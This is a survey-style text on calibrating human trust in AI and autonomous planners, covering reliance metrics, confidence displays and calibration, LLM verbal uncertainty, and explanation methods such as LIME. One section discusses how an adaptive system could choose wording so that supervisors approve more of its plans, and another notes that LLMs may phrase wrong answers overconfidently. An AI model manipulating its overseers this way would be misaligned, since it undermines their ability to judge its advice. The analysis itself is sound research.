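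One reason to calibrate trust, according to Lee and See, is that it guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for the user to understand the automation fully. Supervisors of the escort vehicle might learn to approve any plan with a reported chance of escape above 70%. This rule might produce excellent decisions on the roads where they trained, but it would fail on a network with few sensors, where the planner's reports are less accurate. A supervisor whose trust depended on sensor coverage would hesitate there, even after making the same decisions as the others in training.

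Israelsen and Ahmed have the better case on what to measure, because trust can be shown to be well calibrated only through indirect signs. Users' own judgement is an especially weak sign. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did not measure the system's performance, so it asked users whether their trust matched that performance. People who trust a system too much would presumably say that their trust was about right. But Lee and See's point still affects how a designer should test behaviour. A test that includes conditions users did not meet in training can show whether good decisions carry over, without measuring trust directly.

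### Misuse and disuse rates

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as agreeing with a system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Reliance can then be measured by the misuse rate, which is the share of unsound plans that the user accepts, and the disuse rate, which is the share of sound plans that the user rejects. Both rates are zero when reliance is perfect.

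Suppose an escort supervisor reviews 100 plans, 80 sound and 20 unsound, and accepts 76 of the sound plans and 12 of the unsound ones. After the designer adds a reassuring display, the supervisor accepts 79 sound plans and 18 unsound ones.

| | Original display | Reassuring display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted, of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Unsound plans accepted, of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Disuse rate | 5% | 1.25% |
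| Misuse rate | 60% | 90% |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 84 | 81 |

The supervisor accepts more plans and would probably report more trust, but makes three fewer right decisions, because they accept three more sound plans but also six more unsound ones. Their decisions are barely better than approving every plan, which would be right 80 times.

The effect of the display depends on how good the planner is. If s is the share of plans that are sound, d the disuse rate and m the misuse rate, then

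share of right decisions = 1 − s·d − (1 − s)·m.

If 95% of the plans were sound and both rates stayed as they are in the table, the supervisor would be right about 92% of the time with the original display and 94% with the reassuring one. The supervisor is right more often with the reassuring display once more than about 89% of plans are sound, so a designer who tested it only with a very reliable planner would conclude that it helps. The formula also counts all mistakes equally. If approving an unsound plan is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the reassuring display is worse even when 95% of the plans are sound.

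In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants got no better at telling when the advice was wrong. The explanations made them follow the advice more often, by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. Participants correctly overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Appropriate reliance still rose because the advice was right often enough that following it more helped overall.

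A study has to report the rates of both overreliance and underreliance, because an assurance can reduce one while increasing the other. For example, cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance (*Does More Advice Help?*, 2024). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen measured overreliance directly, but only eight measured underreliance.

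The rates also need a benchmark, a point *Explain To Decide* (2023) makes about indicators of reliance in general. An acceptance rate of 88% means little without knowing how many plans were sound. Comparing people's results with and without an aid is not enough either, because their results can improve even when they gain only a small part of the aid's possible benefit. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Compared with the best possible use of the aids, people used them less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

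The disuse rate is particularly hard to measure in real missions. If a supervisor approves a bad plan, the outcome may show that the plan was bad, but if the supervisor rejects a plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Designers can avoid this problem in simulation, where they can run the rejected plans too.

### The user's choice before and after advice

Misuse and disuse rates do not show why a user accepted a plan. The supervisor might have followed the planner's advice, or might have wanted to take that route anyway. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that separate these cases. The user decides alone, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. The measures, as Raees and Papangelis describe them, cover only the cases in which the user's first choice and the advice differ and one of them is right:

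- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first choice and right advice in which the user switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first choice and wrong advice in which the user keeps the first choice.

Suppose each of the 100 plans is a choice between a northern and a southern road, and the supervisor picks a road before seeing the plan. On the 80 sound plans, the supervisor picks the right road 60 times and switches to it after seeing the plan in 16 of the other 20 cases. On the 20 unsound plans, the supervisor picks the same wrong road as the planner 10 times and keeps it. The other 10 times, the supervisor picks the right road and sticks to it in 8 cases. The supervisor therefore accepts 76 sound and 12 unsound plans, the same totals as before, and relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 80%.

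Suppose the reassuring display leaves the first choices unchanged but leads the supervisor to switch on 19 of the 20 mistakes that the planner's advice could correct, and to keep only 2 of the 10 right roads that the planner advises against. Relative AI reliance rises to 95%, while relative self-reliance falls to 20%. The number of right decisions drops by only three, which doesn't reflect how far the supervisor has stopped using their own judgement.

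The measures can also separate people with identical totals. A colleague might pick the right road alone on 74 of the 80 sound plans, switch to it on 2 of the remaining 6, and keep the right road in all 8 cases where only the planner is wrong. The colleague also accepts 76 sound and 12 unsound plans, but has a relative AI reliance of 33% and a relative self-reliance of 100%. The colleague hardly uses the planner's advice, so an assurance that gave good reasons to follow it might help. The original supervisor would gain more from help noticing the mistakes they share with the planner.

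Schemmer's measures leave out these shared mistakes, which account for 10 of the original supervisor's 16 wrong decisions. An assurance that warned the supervisor when both the supervisor and the system were wrong would be valuable, but it would not improve either score. An alternative by Cabitza and colleagues classifies all eight combinations of first choice, advice and final choice, so it can count the cases in which a user ends up right after a wrong first choice and wrong advice.

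Asking for a first choice may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, since it makes people think about the task before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of procedure, 20 relied on laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI systems. Their results may not apply to a trained supervisor who has no time to plan a route before the vehicle proposes one. Misuse and disuse rates from a realistic simulation are probably the better measure for such a supervisor.

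### Cues that respond to the user's behaviour

A system that can observe users' reliance during use can respond when they trust it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada built a method for doing this because such users may not see the evidence that would correct their trust.

Their framework uses four quantities. A is the chance that the automation succeeds at a task, and M is the chance that the user succeeds by hand. T is the user's estimate of A, and M′ is the user's estimate of M. The system detects overtrust when

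T > M′ although M > A,

which means that the user believes the automation is better when the user is in fact better. Undertrust is the reverse. The system cannot observe T or M′, but if the user hands over the task, it infers that T is greater than M′. The designer has to supply estimates of A and M.

Okamura and Yamada had 116 online participants inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking the image themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% reliable in bad weather, and the researchers designed the images so that people would succeed more than 75% of the time by eye. An indicator always showed the drone's reliability. If a participant chose automatic inspection in bad weather after making the same mistake at either of the previous two checkpoints, the system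 gave a cue, which was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea".

Participants who got no cue kept choosing the automatic inspection in bad weather, even though the indicator showed that its reliability had dropped. The cues changed people's choices, but only one of the groups with cues was significantly better than the group without them at telling potholes from sound road. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that cues change behaviour than that they improve results. Participants might also have learned simply to obey the warning, relying on the cue instead of the drone.

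This definition of overtrust is close to Israelsen and Ahmed's position. The system would not detect overtrust in a participant who wrongly believed that the drone never failed in good weather, because handing over the inspection was still the right choice. Inferring beliefs from choices is also uncertain. Someone who knew the drone was unreliable might still choose automatic inspection because it takes less effort, and a cue about reliability would not tell that person anything new.

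Later systems adapt in other ways. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue, then compares the two to decide whether to show the cue. This spares people from monitoring cues all the time, which can add to their workload. Explanations that always support the AI's answer can cause overreliance, so the assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives supporting explanations when users' trust is low and reasons against its answer when trust is high. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, these adaptations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

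These systems come close to the tutoring assurances that Israelsen and Ahmed could not find in 2019. Okamura and Yamada's method reacts to a user's recent choices, but its rule does not change as the user gains experience.

### Whether adaptive cues manipulate users

A system that can predict which signals make a person rely on it could use them just to get its plans approved. Suppose a supervisor approves more of the escort vehicle's plans when it reports "a 70% chance of escape" than when it reports "a 30% chance of capture". The vehicle could choose whichever wording gets more approvals without ever making a false statement. A vendor that earns more when people use its system more would have a reason to build such a system.

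Israelsen distinguishes people who work with an agent from its puppets, arguing that an assurance cannot force anyone to act. This does not answer the objection that assurances can manipulate people, because manipulation usually works by changing what people believe or notice. A supervisor who reads "70%" is free to reject the plan but may still have been misled by the wording.

The goal of the adaptation matters. Okamura and Yamada's system shows a warning when the user would do better by hand, so it can discourage people from using the automation. Designers can use the misuse and disuse rates to test whether a system optimises for acceptance or for appropriate reliance. The first kind will tend to lower disuse and raise misuse, as the reassuring display did, while the second should not let misuse rise. However, someone has to decide which plans count as sound. If the planner gives speed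 more weight than the supervisor does, its cues could steer the supervisor towards decisions that are right only by the planner's standard.

Designers could also limit how the system adapts. A cue that prompts users to recheck evidence leaves the decision with them, unlike wording that exploits a known bias. In the drone experiment, participants could compare the warning with the reliability indicator. Selective displays are more worrying, because a system that shows its confidence only when this will change the user's decision also controls what the user doesn't see. Letting users open the full report at any time and telling them that the display adapts to their behaviour would both reduce this problem. Users might then discount the cues, but a cue that works only when users don't know its purpose is hard to defend.

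Displays that never adapt also influence people, since a designer has to choose some wording and layout. Influence is therefore unavoidable, but only a predictive display can learn one person's weaknesses. This justifies stricter checks on adaptive systems, including checks of their effects on individual users as well as their average effects.

Even a well-intentioned assurance can lead to inappropriate reliance, because the system needs an estimate of its own reliability to decide when the user is wrong. If the escort planner has a faulty model of the pursuer, it may overestimate its chance of success and fail to warn a supervisor who trusts it. It may also treat a supervisor who rightly rejects its plans as undertrusting it, and encourage them to accept. Okamura and Yamada tested only cues against overtrust, in a simulation where they controlled the drone's reliability and so knew when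 participants were wrong.

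## Confidence reports

Outside a simulation, a system has to estimate its own chance of success. A confidence report, such as the escort planner's 70% chance of escape, is an assurance that gives this estimate to a user who may act on it. The agent estimates its uncertainty, expresses it as a probability or a level, and displays it. The user then judges whether the reported confidence is high enough to make relying on the agent worthwhile. An error at any of these steps can lead to a bad decision.

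### From an estimate to a decision

The escort planner could estimate the vehicle's chance of escape by simulation. It would draw the pursuer's position from its current probabilities, run the mission along the northern route, and repeat this 10,000 times. If the vehicle escaped in 7,000 of the runs, the planner would report a 70% chance.

A language model's confidence can be estimated from the probabilities it computes for each possible next piece of text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions, took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For open-ended questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Another method is to ask the model for a percentage, but they cite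 evidence that this is less accurate than using the internal probabilities.

A designer can display a system's confidence as a number, a word, a colour or a movement. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) proposes a robot that turns slowly and hesitantly towards a person before giving advice in which it has low confidence.

What the supervisor should do with the report depends on the stakes. Suppose an escape is worth 1, a capture costs 3 and staying put is worth 0. If the chance of escape is p, approving the plan is worth on average

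p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3.

Approving a plan has a positive expected gain only if the chance of escape is above 75%, so the supervisor should approve plans above that threshold and otherwise keep the vehicle where it is. A plan with an 80% chance of escape has an expected gain of 0.2. But if the planner reports 80% when the true chance is 60%, a supervisor who reasons correctly will still approve the plan and take on an expected loss of 0.6, solely because the report was wrong.

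The threshold changes with the mission. If the loss from a capture were 9 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 90%. If the supervisor could drive the vehicle out by remote control with an 80% chance of escape, the plan would have to beat 80%. This is a good reason to report a probability instead of a level. Suppose a designer labels every plan above 70% "high confidence". In the original mission, a supervisor who approves all such plans will accept one with a 72% chance of escape, at an expected loss of 0.12. The designer has in effect chosen the supervisor's threshold without knowing how large the loss from a capture would be.

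Users also weigh a report against their confidence in themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, rated their confidence and then saw an AI system's answer. Each additional point of confidence lowered by about 42% the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer. They got only 49.8% right after seeing the system's answers, although they had been told it was right about 76% of the time, which suggests that their confidence did not match their ability. Users who overrate themselves require too high a reported confidence before they accept an answer, and a more accurate report will not correct this on its own.

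### Noise and ignorance

The same confidence score can result from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a ground sensor's random false alarms, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when the planner has few records of how a pursuer behaves in mountains, and more data can reduce it. Israelsen and Ahmed mention work that maps both kinds for every pixel of an image, but they swap the labels, calling them "epistemic (input) and aleatoric (model)".

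Bayesian neural networks can separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to ignorance. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the weights, so a designer can draw many versions of the network and compare their predictions. If every version gives the escort vehicle a 60% chance of escape, the uncertainty is mostly noise. If half the versions give 95% because they treat the pursuer as keeping to the highway, and the other half give 25% because they treat it as patrolling the back roads, the average is still 60%, but it reflects ignorance about the pursuer's habits.

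With the payoffs above, the supervisor should reject the plan in both cases, because 60% is below 75%. In the second case, though, the supervisor could then send out a drone, which Israelsen includes in the example as a mobile sensor, to find out where the pursuer patrols. Half the time, the drone would show that the true chance is 95%, and approving the plan would then bring an expected gain of 0.8. Otherwise, the supervisor would reject the plan and gain nothing. Scouting is therefore worth up to 0.4 on average in the second case and nothing in the first. A supervisor who sees only "60%" can't tell whether scouting would help.

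Separating the two also helps on unfamiliar tasks. Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction, become less certain as a case gets further from their training data. Reported confidence should likewise drop when the escort vehicle enters an unfamiliar road network. A planner that accounts only for sensor noise would report as much confidence there as on familiar roads.

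### Calibrated probabilities

Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies, which nobody can check on one mission, because the vehicle either escapes or does not. Researchers instead group many reports of similar size into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

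ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|.

Here N is the number of cases, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence and acc(Bₘ) is the share that succeeded. A value of zero means that average confidence equals the share of successes in every bin.

This made-up example compares two planners on 100 simulated missions each:

| Planner | Reported chance | Missions | Escapes | Success rate | Gap |
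|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| First | 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | None |
| Second | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% | None |
| Second | 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |

Both planners have an ECE of 0.06 (0.6 × 0.10 for the first and 0.4 × 0.15 for the second). But the first planner's error does no harm to a supervisor with a 75% threshold, who approves the plans marked 90%, because those plans succeed 80% of the time, which is still above the threshold. The second planner leads the same supervisor to approve 40 plans that succeed 65% of the time, each with an expected loss of 0.4. A designer who knows the threshold should therefore look closely at the reports near it. The ECE also ignores direction, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, so a nonzero value can come from overconfidence, which encourages misuse, from underconfidence, which encourages disuse, or from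 both.

Perfect calibration is not enough to make a report useful. A planner that succeeds on 70% of its missions and reports 70% every time has an ECE of zero, but the supervisor learns nothing about which missions will fail. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, using the area under the curve (AUC), which in their study is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every incorrect one.

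A planner can also become overconfident in a less obvious way, by choosing between options. Suppose two roads each offer a true 70% chance of escape, and the planner's estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The planner recommends the road with the higher estimate. Three times in four, at least one estimate is 80%, so the supervisor sees 80% and approves a plan with an expected loss of 0.2. Although the estimates for each road are right on average, the reported ones are too high on average because the planner tends to select its own overestimates. A designer should therefore measure calibration on the plans that reach the supervisor, not on every plan considered.

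### Experiments with confidence displays

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, wanted users' trust to follow a robot's performance from moment to moment. As Israelsen describes it, participants guided a robot along a set path, avoiding obstacles, while attending to secondary tasks. A display showed the robot's confidence as high, neutral or low, depending on its mode, which participants had no other way of knowing. They rated their trust every 20 seconds, and the researchers recorded how often they switched between partial and full autonomy. The indicator reduced both misuse and disuse.

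The result is encouraging, but the indicator reported a mode set by the experiment, which is much easier than estimating reliability in the field. Israelsen remarks that most robots at the time could not quantify their own reliability. The experiment shows that people can use an accurate three-level report, but it did not test whether a robot could produce one.

The sensor-uncertainty panel by Hutchins and colleagues relied instead on experts, who had to assign confidence values in advance for every scenario the vehicle might meet, according to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog or a jammed sensor, already produce 1,024 scenarios. Experts also cannot rate a situation nobody has thought of, which is where a supervisor most needs a warning. The five-factor self-confidence score does not need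 these ratings because it calculates its values from information the planner already has from setting up and solving the task, but these calculations can be wrong in ways an expert would notice.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a controlled test of confidence displays in AI-assisted decisions. The 72 online participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice trials with feedback, each participant did 40 trials, first making a prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them saw the model's confidence, expressed as being correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated, so the confidence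 shown matched its accuracy.

Without the confidence display, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence. With the display, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, but it made little difference when confidence was between 50% and 80%. The effect was the same when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. The display therefore calibrated their reliance, but their final answers were no more accurate.

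Zhang and colleagues explain this by the fact that cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. The model was right 75% of the time and participants 65%. Participants did worse than the model at every level of confidence, although the gap was smaller when its confidence was low. The model's reported confidence was always above the participants' own chance of being right, so they would have done best on average by accepting every prediction. Low-confidence warnings were accurate, but participants responded by falling back on their own judgement, which was even less reliable. Participants could see marital status, and knowing that the model had no data on it did not significantly change how often they relied on the model.

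A confidence report can thus improve decisions only if the user has a better option when confidence is low. The escort supervisor may have one, since they can receive intelligence about the pursuer that the vehicle lacks, or keep the vehicle where it is. The census participants had neither option. The experiment was also fairly small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

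### Uncertainty in a language model's words

Users of a language model usually see no probability and have to judge its confidence from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues studied how well they do this, with 301 participants and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence and with whether the answer was correct.

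The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, but their ordinary explanations did not convey this confidence to users. Participants who read the explanations had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. They also overestimated the answers' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than the others.

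Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, which probably made hard questions more common than in ordinary use, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. Participants who expected a model's usual performance would have guessed too high. But this can't explain why they were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

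In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' estimates rose with the confidence of the wording. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, compared with 9 for answers that gave only the expression of uncertainty.

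Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people can interpret verbal cues about uncertainty appropriately, but their results also allow a more worrying reading. The researchers balanced the wordings across questions, so "I am sure" was not a sign that the model's internal confidence was high, yet participants still responded to it. A model always instructed to sound sure would presumably have raised their confidence in its wrong answers just as easily.

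The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They set two confidence cut-offs and kept only the ratings in which the participant had happened to see the matching wording, for instance "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these ratings, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. As in the census experiment, however, participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, so their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

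No participant in this simulation used a model whose wording was consistently informative. Someone who did might learn to pay more attention to "I am not sure", so the benefit could be larger in practice. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. The effect of length is more likely to last, because it comes from how people read.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why a model with fairly good internal confidence writes overconfident explanations. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever text makes that answer most likely, which would read as a firm defence of it.

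Even an honest verbal report of confidence is less precise than a number. A supervisor with a 75% confidence threshold cannot tell whether "somewhat sure" is above it, and two supervisors may read the phrase differently. Words are adequate for a rough warning, but a user who has to compare a report with a threshold also needs a number.

### How users come to rely on bad reports

The most dangerous failure is a report that is confident and wrong, because it gives the user a reason to stop checking. Users seldom discover the error quickly. If the planner reports an 80% chance of escape and the true chance is 60%, the vehicle still has about a one-in-three chance of escaping on at least four of its first five missions, which would give the supervisor a record that fits the report. Israelsen makes the related point that people have a limited ability to estimate reliability from one instance at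 a time. The designer therefore has to keep a log of reports and outcomes, and it should cover the conditions in which people will use the system. Some methods attach a statistical guarantee to a prediction, but calibration on old missions is evidence about a new kind of road network only if the new network resembles the old ones.

One response is to check the input as well as the output. Israelsen's Quadrant III includes a model that predicts failures from the image itself rather than from the classifier's confidence. This can help when the classifier is confident about an image unlike those it was trained on, though the checking model can also make mistakes.

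Users can also misread an accurate report. Zhang and colleagues used "N times out of 10" because earlier research found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they caution that some people may not interpret a numeric score meaningfully, particularly in complex tasks. Chen and colleagues, whose work Israelsen surveys, suggest replacing confusing probabilities with ranges. But "9 times out of 10" covers everything from 85% to 95% after rounding, which is too coarse for a supervisor whose threshold is 90%. A range such as 65% to 85% may better reflect the planner's uncertainty, but it includes values on both sides of a 75% threshold, so the supervisor must decide which to act on.

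Users also need to know what the number refers to. "Confidence: 80%" could mean an 80% chance of escape or an 80% chance that the planner has found the best route, which may still be a poor one. The sentence in the census experiment avoided this problem by naming both the event (a correct prediction) and the group of cases the frequency applied to.

Most alarms display only two levels. In the earlier example, the same sensor alarm left a 69% chance that the pursuer was on the eastern road in one situation and an 8% chance in another. A likelihood alarm would show this difference by adding a level of confidence to the alert. Yang and Shah at MIT believe that such alarms would reduce the "cry wolf" effect of frequent false alarms, according to Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines*.

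The experiments also give some evidence that the effect of leaving out a confidence report depends on the setting. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the ordinary explanations stated the answer flatly and then justified it, and participants overestimated how accurate the answers were. This fits the idea that people take silence about uncertainty as certainty. The census participants who saw no confidence score relied on the model at about the same rate for every prediction, and so relied too little on its strongest ones.

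A designer can remove some of this ambiguity by giving the display a separate state for "no estimate available". If the escort planner's simulation has not finished, or the road network is too unfamiliar for the planner's probabilities to be meaningful, the supervisor should see that state instead of a blank space or the last number calculated. A default of 50% would be no better, because a supervisor could not distinguish it from a real estimate that the vehicle has a 50% chance of escaping.

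## Explanations

A confidence report gives the escort supervisor the planner's estimated chance of success but no reasons for it. Suppose the planner avoids the eastern road because a sensor there has raised an alarm, and the supervisor knows that engineers are testing that sensor this morning. If the display shows only "20% chance of escape", the supervisor can't tell that the test may have affected the estimate. If it also mentions the alarm, the supervisor can correct the planner. But reasons can mislead, because they may sound convincing when the advice is wrong or may have played no part in the decision.

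### Interpretable models and explained models

Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish interpretable models, such as the vehicle's decision tree, from explanations generated afterwards for opaque models. Other researchers, such as Doshi-Velez and Kim, use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably.

Whether people can understand a model depends on its size and on the question they are asking. According to the survey, Huysmans and colleagues compared decision trees, decision tables and sets of rules, and found that trees and tables tended to be easier to interpret. Trees and tables are better suited to questions about a single case, such as why the vehicle turned back at this junction, than to questions about the whole model, such as whether the vehicle generally avoids bridges. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can be expected to understand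 a prediction to which hundreds of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. An engineer may be able to read a tree with a thousand branches in an afternoon, but a supervisor with a pursuer nearby cannot. A short explanation may serve that supervisor better, provided it is accurate enough.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one decision at a time. It fits a simple model that imitates the original one on similar inputs, and needs only the original model's outputs. For a classifier, it works as follows:

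1. Describe the input in parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, each either present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, and run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using no more than a chosen number of parts.

The linear model has the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

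Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)².

Here z is an altered copy of the original, z′ marks each of its parts as present (1) or absent (0), f(z) is the classifier's output for z, π(z) is how close z is to the original, and the weights are the explanation.

Suppose a classifier reads sightings sent in by patrols and estimates the chance that each one describes the pursuer. It gives 90% for "dark truck", 80% for "truck" alone, 30% for "dark" alone and 20% when both words are missing. A linear model fits these outputs exactly, starting at 20% and adding 60 points for "truck" and 10 for "dark". The supervisor can see from these weights that the classifier relies mostly on "truck", which is worrying if trucks are common on the roads.

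The method works badly when a classifier uses words in combination. Suppose it gives 90% if either word is present and 10% if neither is. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit starts at 30% and adds 40 points for each word. It predicts an impossible 110% for the original sighting, and implies that removing one word would lower the estimate by 40 points, when the classifier's estimate would not change. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no faithful linear explanation may exist in such cases. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the example, the linear model is off by 20 points on every copy, so a display could warn the supervisor to ignore the explanation.

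Because LIME removes parts at random, two runs on the same input can also give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in the explanation. Sampling more copies reduces the noise but takes longer. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and around ten minutes to explain one by an image-recognition network.

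LIME can help someone decide whether to use a model at all. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The accuracy score could not reveal this problem because the test posts shared the same quirk. Anyone who read the explanation would have good reason to trust the classifier less.

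### Sentences from a planner's model

A planner like the escort vehicle's contains explicit quantities that a program can turn into sentences. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote a template for each part of such a model, with gaps that the program fills from the planner's current values. Applied to the earlier alarm on the eastern road, their approach could produce these sentences:

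| Part of the planner's model | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | "I advise against the eastern road." |
| Belief about the world | "There is a 69% chance that the pursuer is on the eastern road." |
| Observation | "The eastern sensor has raised an alarm." |
| Sensor model | "This sensor raises an alarm one time in ten when the road is empty." |
| Likely outcome | "There is a 57% chance of capture on the eastern road." |
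| Goals | "The eastern road is dangerous. Avoiding it will slow us down a little." |

To fill in the outcome sentence, the program averages the chance of the outcome across the possible situations, weighting each by its probability. If the chance of capture is 80% with the pursuer on the road and 5% otherwise, the overall chance is 0.69 × 0.80 + 0.31 × 0.05, or about 57%. For the goals, it calculates the expected rewards for safety and speed separately, then chooses wording based on whether each is positive or negative.

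These sentences come from the same model that chose the action, so they describe part of the real decision, whereas LIME approximates it from outside. But they can repeat the model's errors. If the planner overrates its sensor, for example, it will report the overrated figure. The designer also has to write a phrase for every observation and goal, and the planner has to store these quantities explicitly, which a neural network trained to choose routes directly might not do.

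### A scouting robot that explained its advice

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports a test of template explanations in an online simulation and analyses data from 140 participants. Each participant carried out three missions with a simulated robot, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the search again.

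One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants received only the robot's verdict. Others also received its confidence in the verdict ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or the readings of its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The companion paper includes another group, which received the chemical sensor and camera readings but not the microphone's.

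When the robot was always right, neither the confidence figure nor the three readings made a significant difference to any measure. For the robot with the faulty camera, the results were:

| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Right decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
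| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Misuse rate (estimated) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |
| Disuse rate (estimated) | 22% | 19% | 9% | 4% |

The last two rows are rough estimates from the published averages. Wang and colleagues put the robot's errors at 16.7% of decisions. Participants who follow right advice decide correctly, so the gap between the share of advice followed and the share of right decisions comes from wrong advice. In the verdict-only group, this gap is 2.3 percentage points. These participants therefore accepted wrong advice in about 9.5% of all decisions and rejected it in 7.2%, which gives a misuse rate of 57%. In their other rejections, they turned down right advice. The estimates assume that the error rate was the same in every group.

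Participants who saw three readings or a confidence figure chose better when to follow the robot's advice, though they didn't follow it significantly more often. The estimated misuse and disuse rates both fell, which would not have happened if the explanations had only made people more willing to accept advice. The confidence figure was informative because the faulty camera's readings sometimes conflicted with those of the other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong verdicts. The three readings let participants notice the conflict themselves, for instance when the camera showed nothing but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation. Participants with only two readings might suspect the camera, but they had no other evidence about gunmen.

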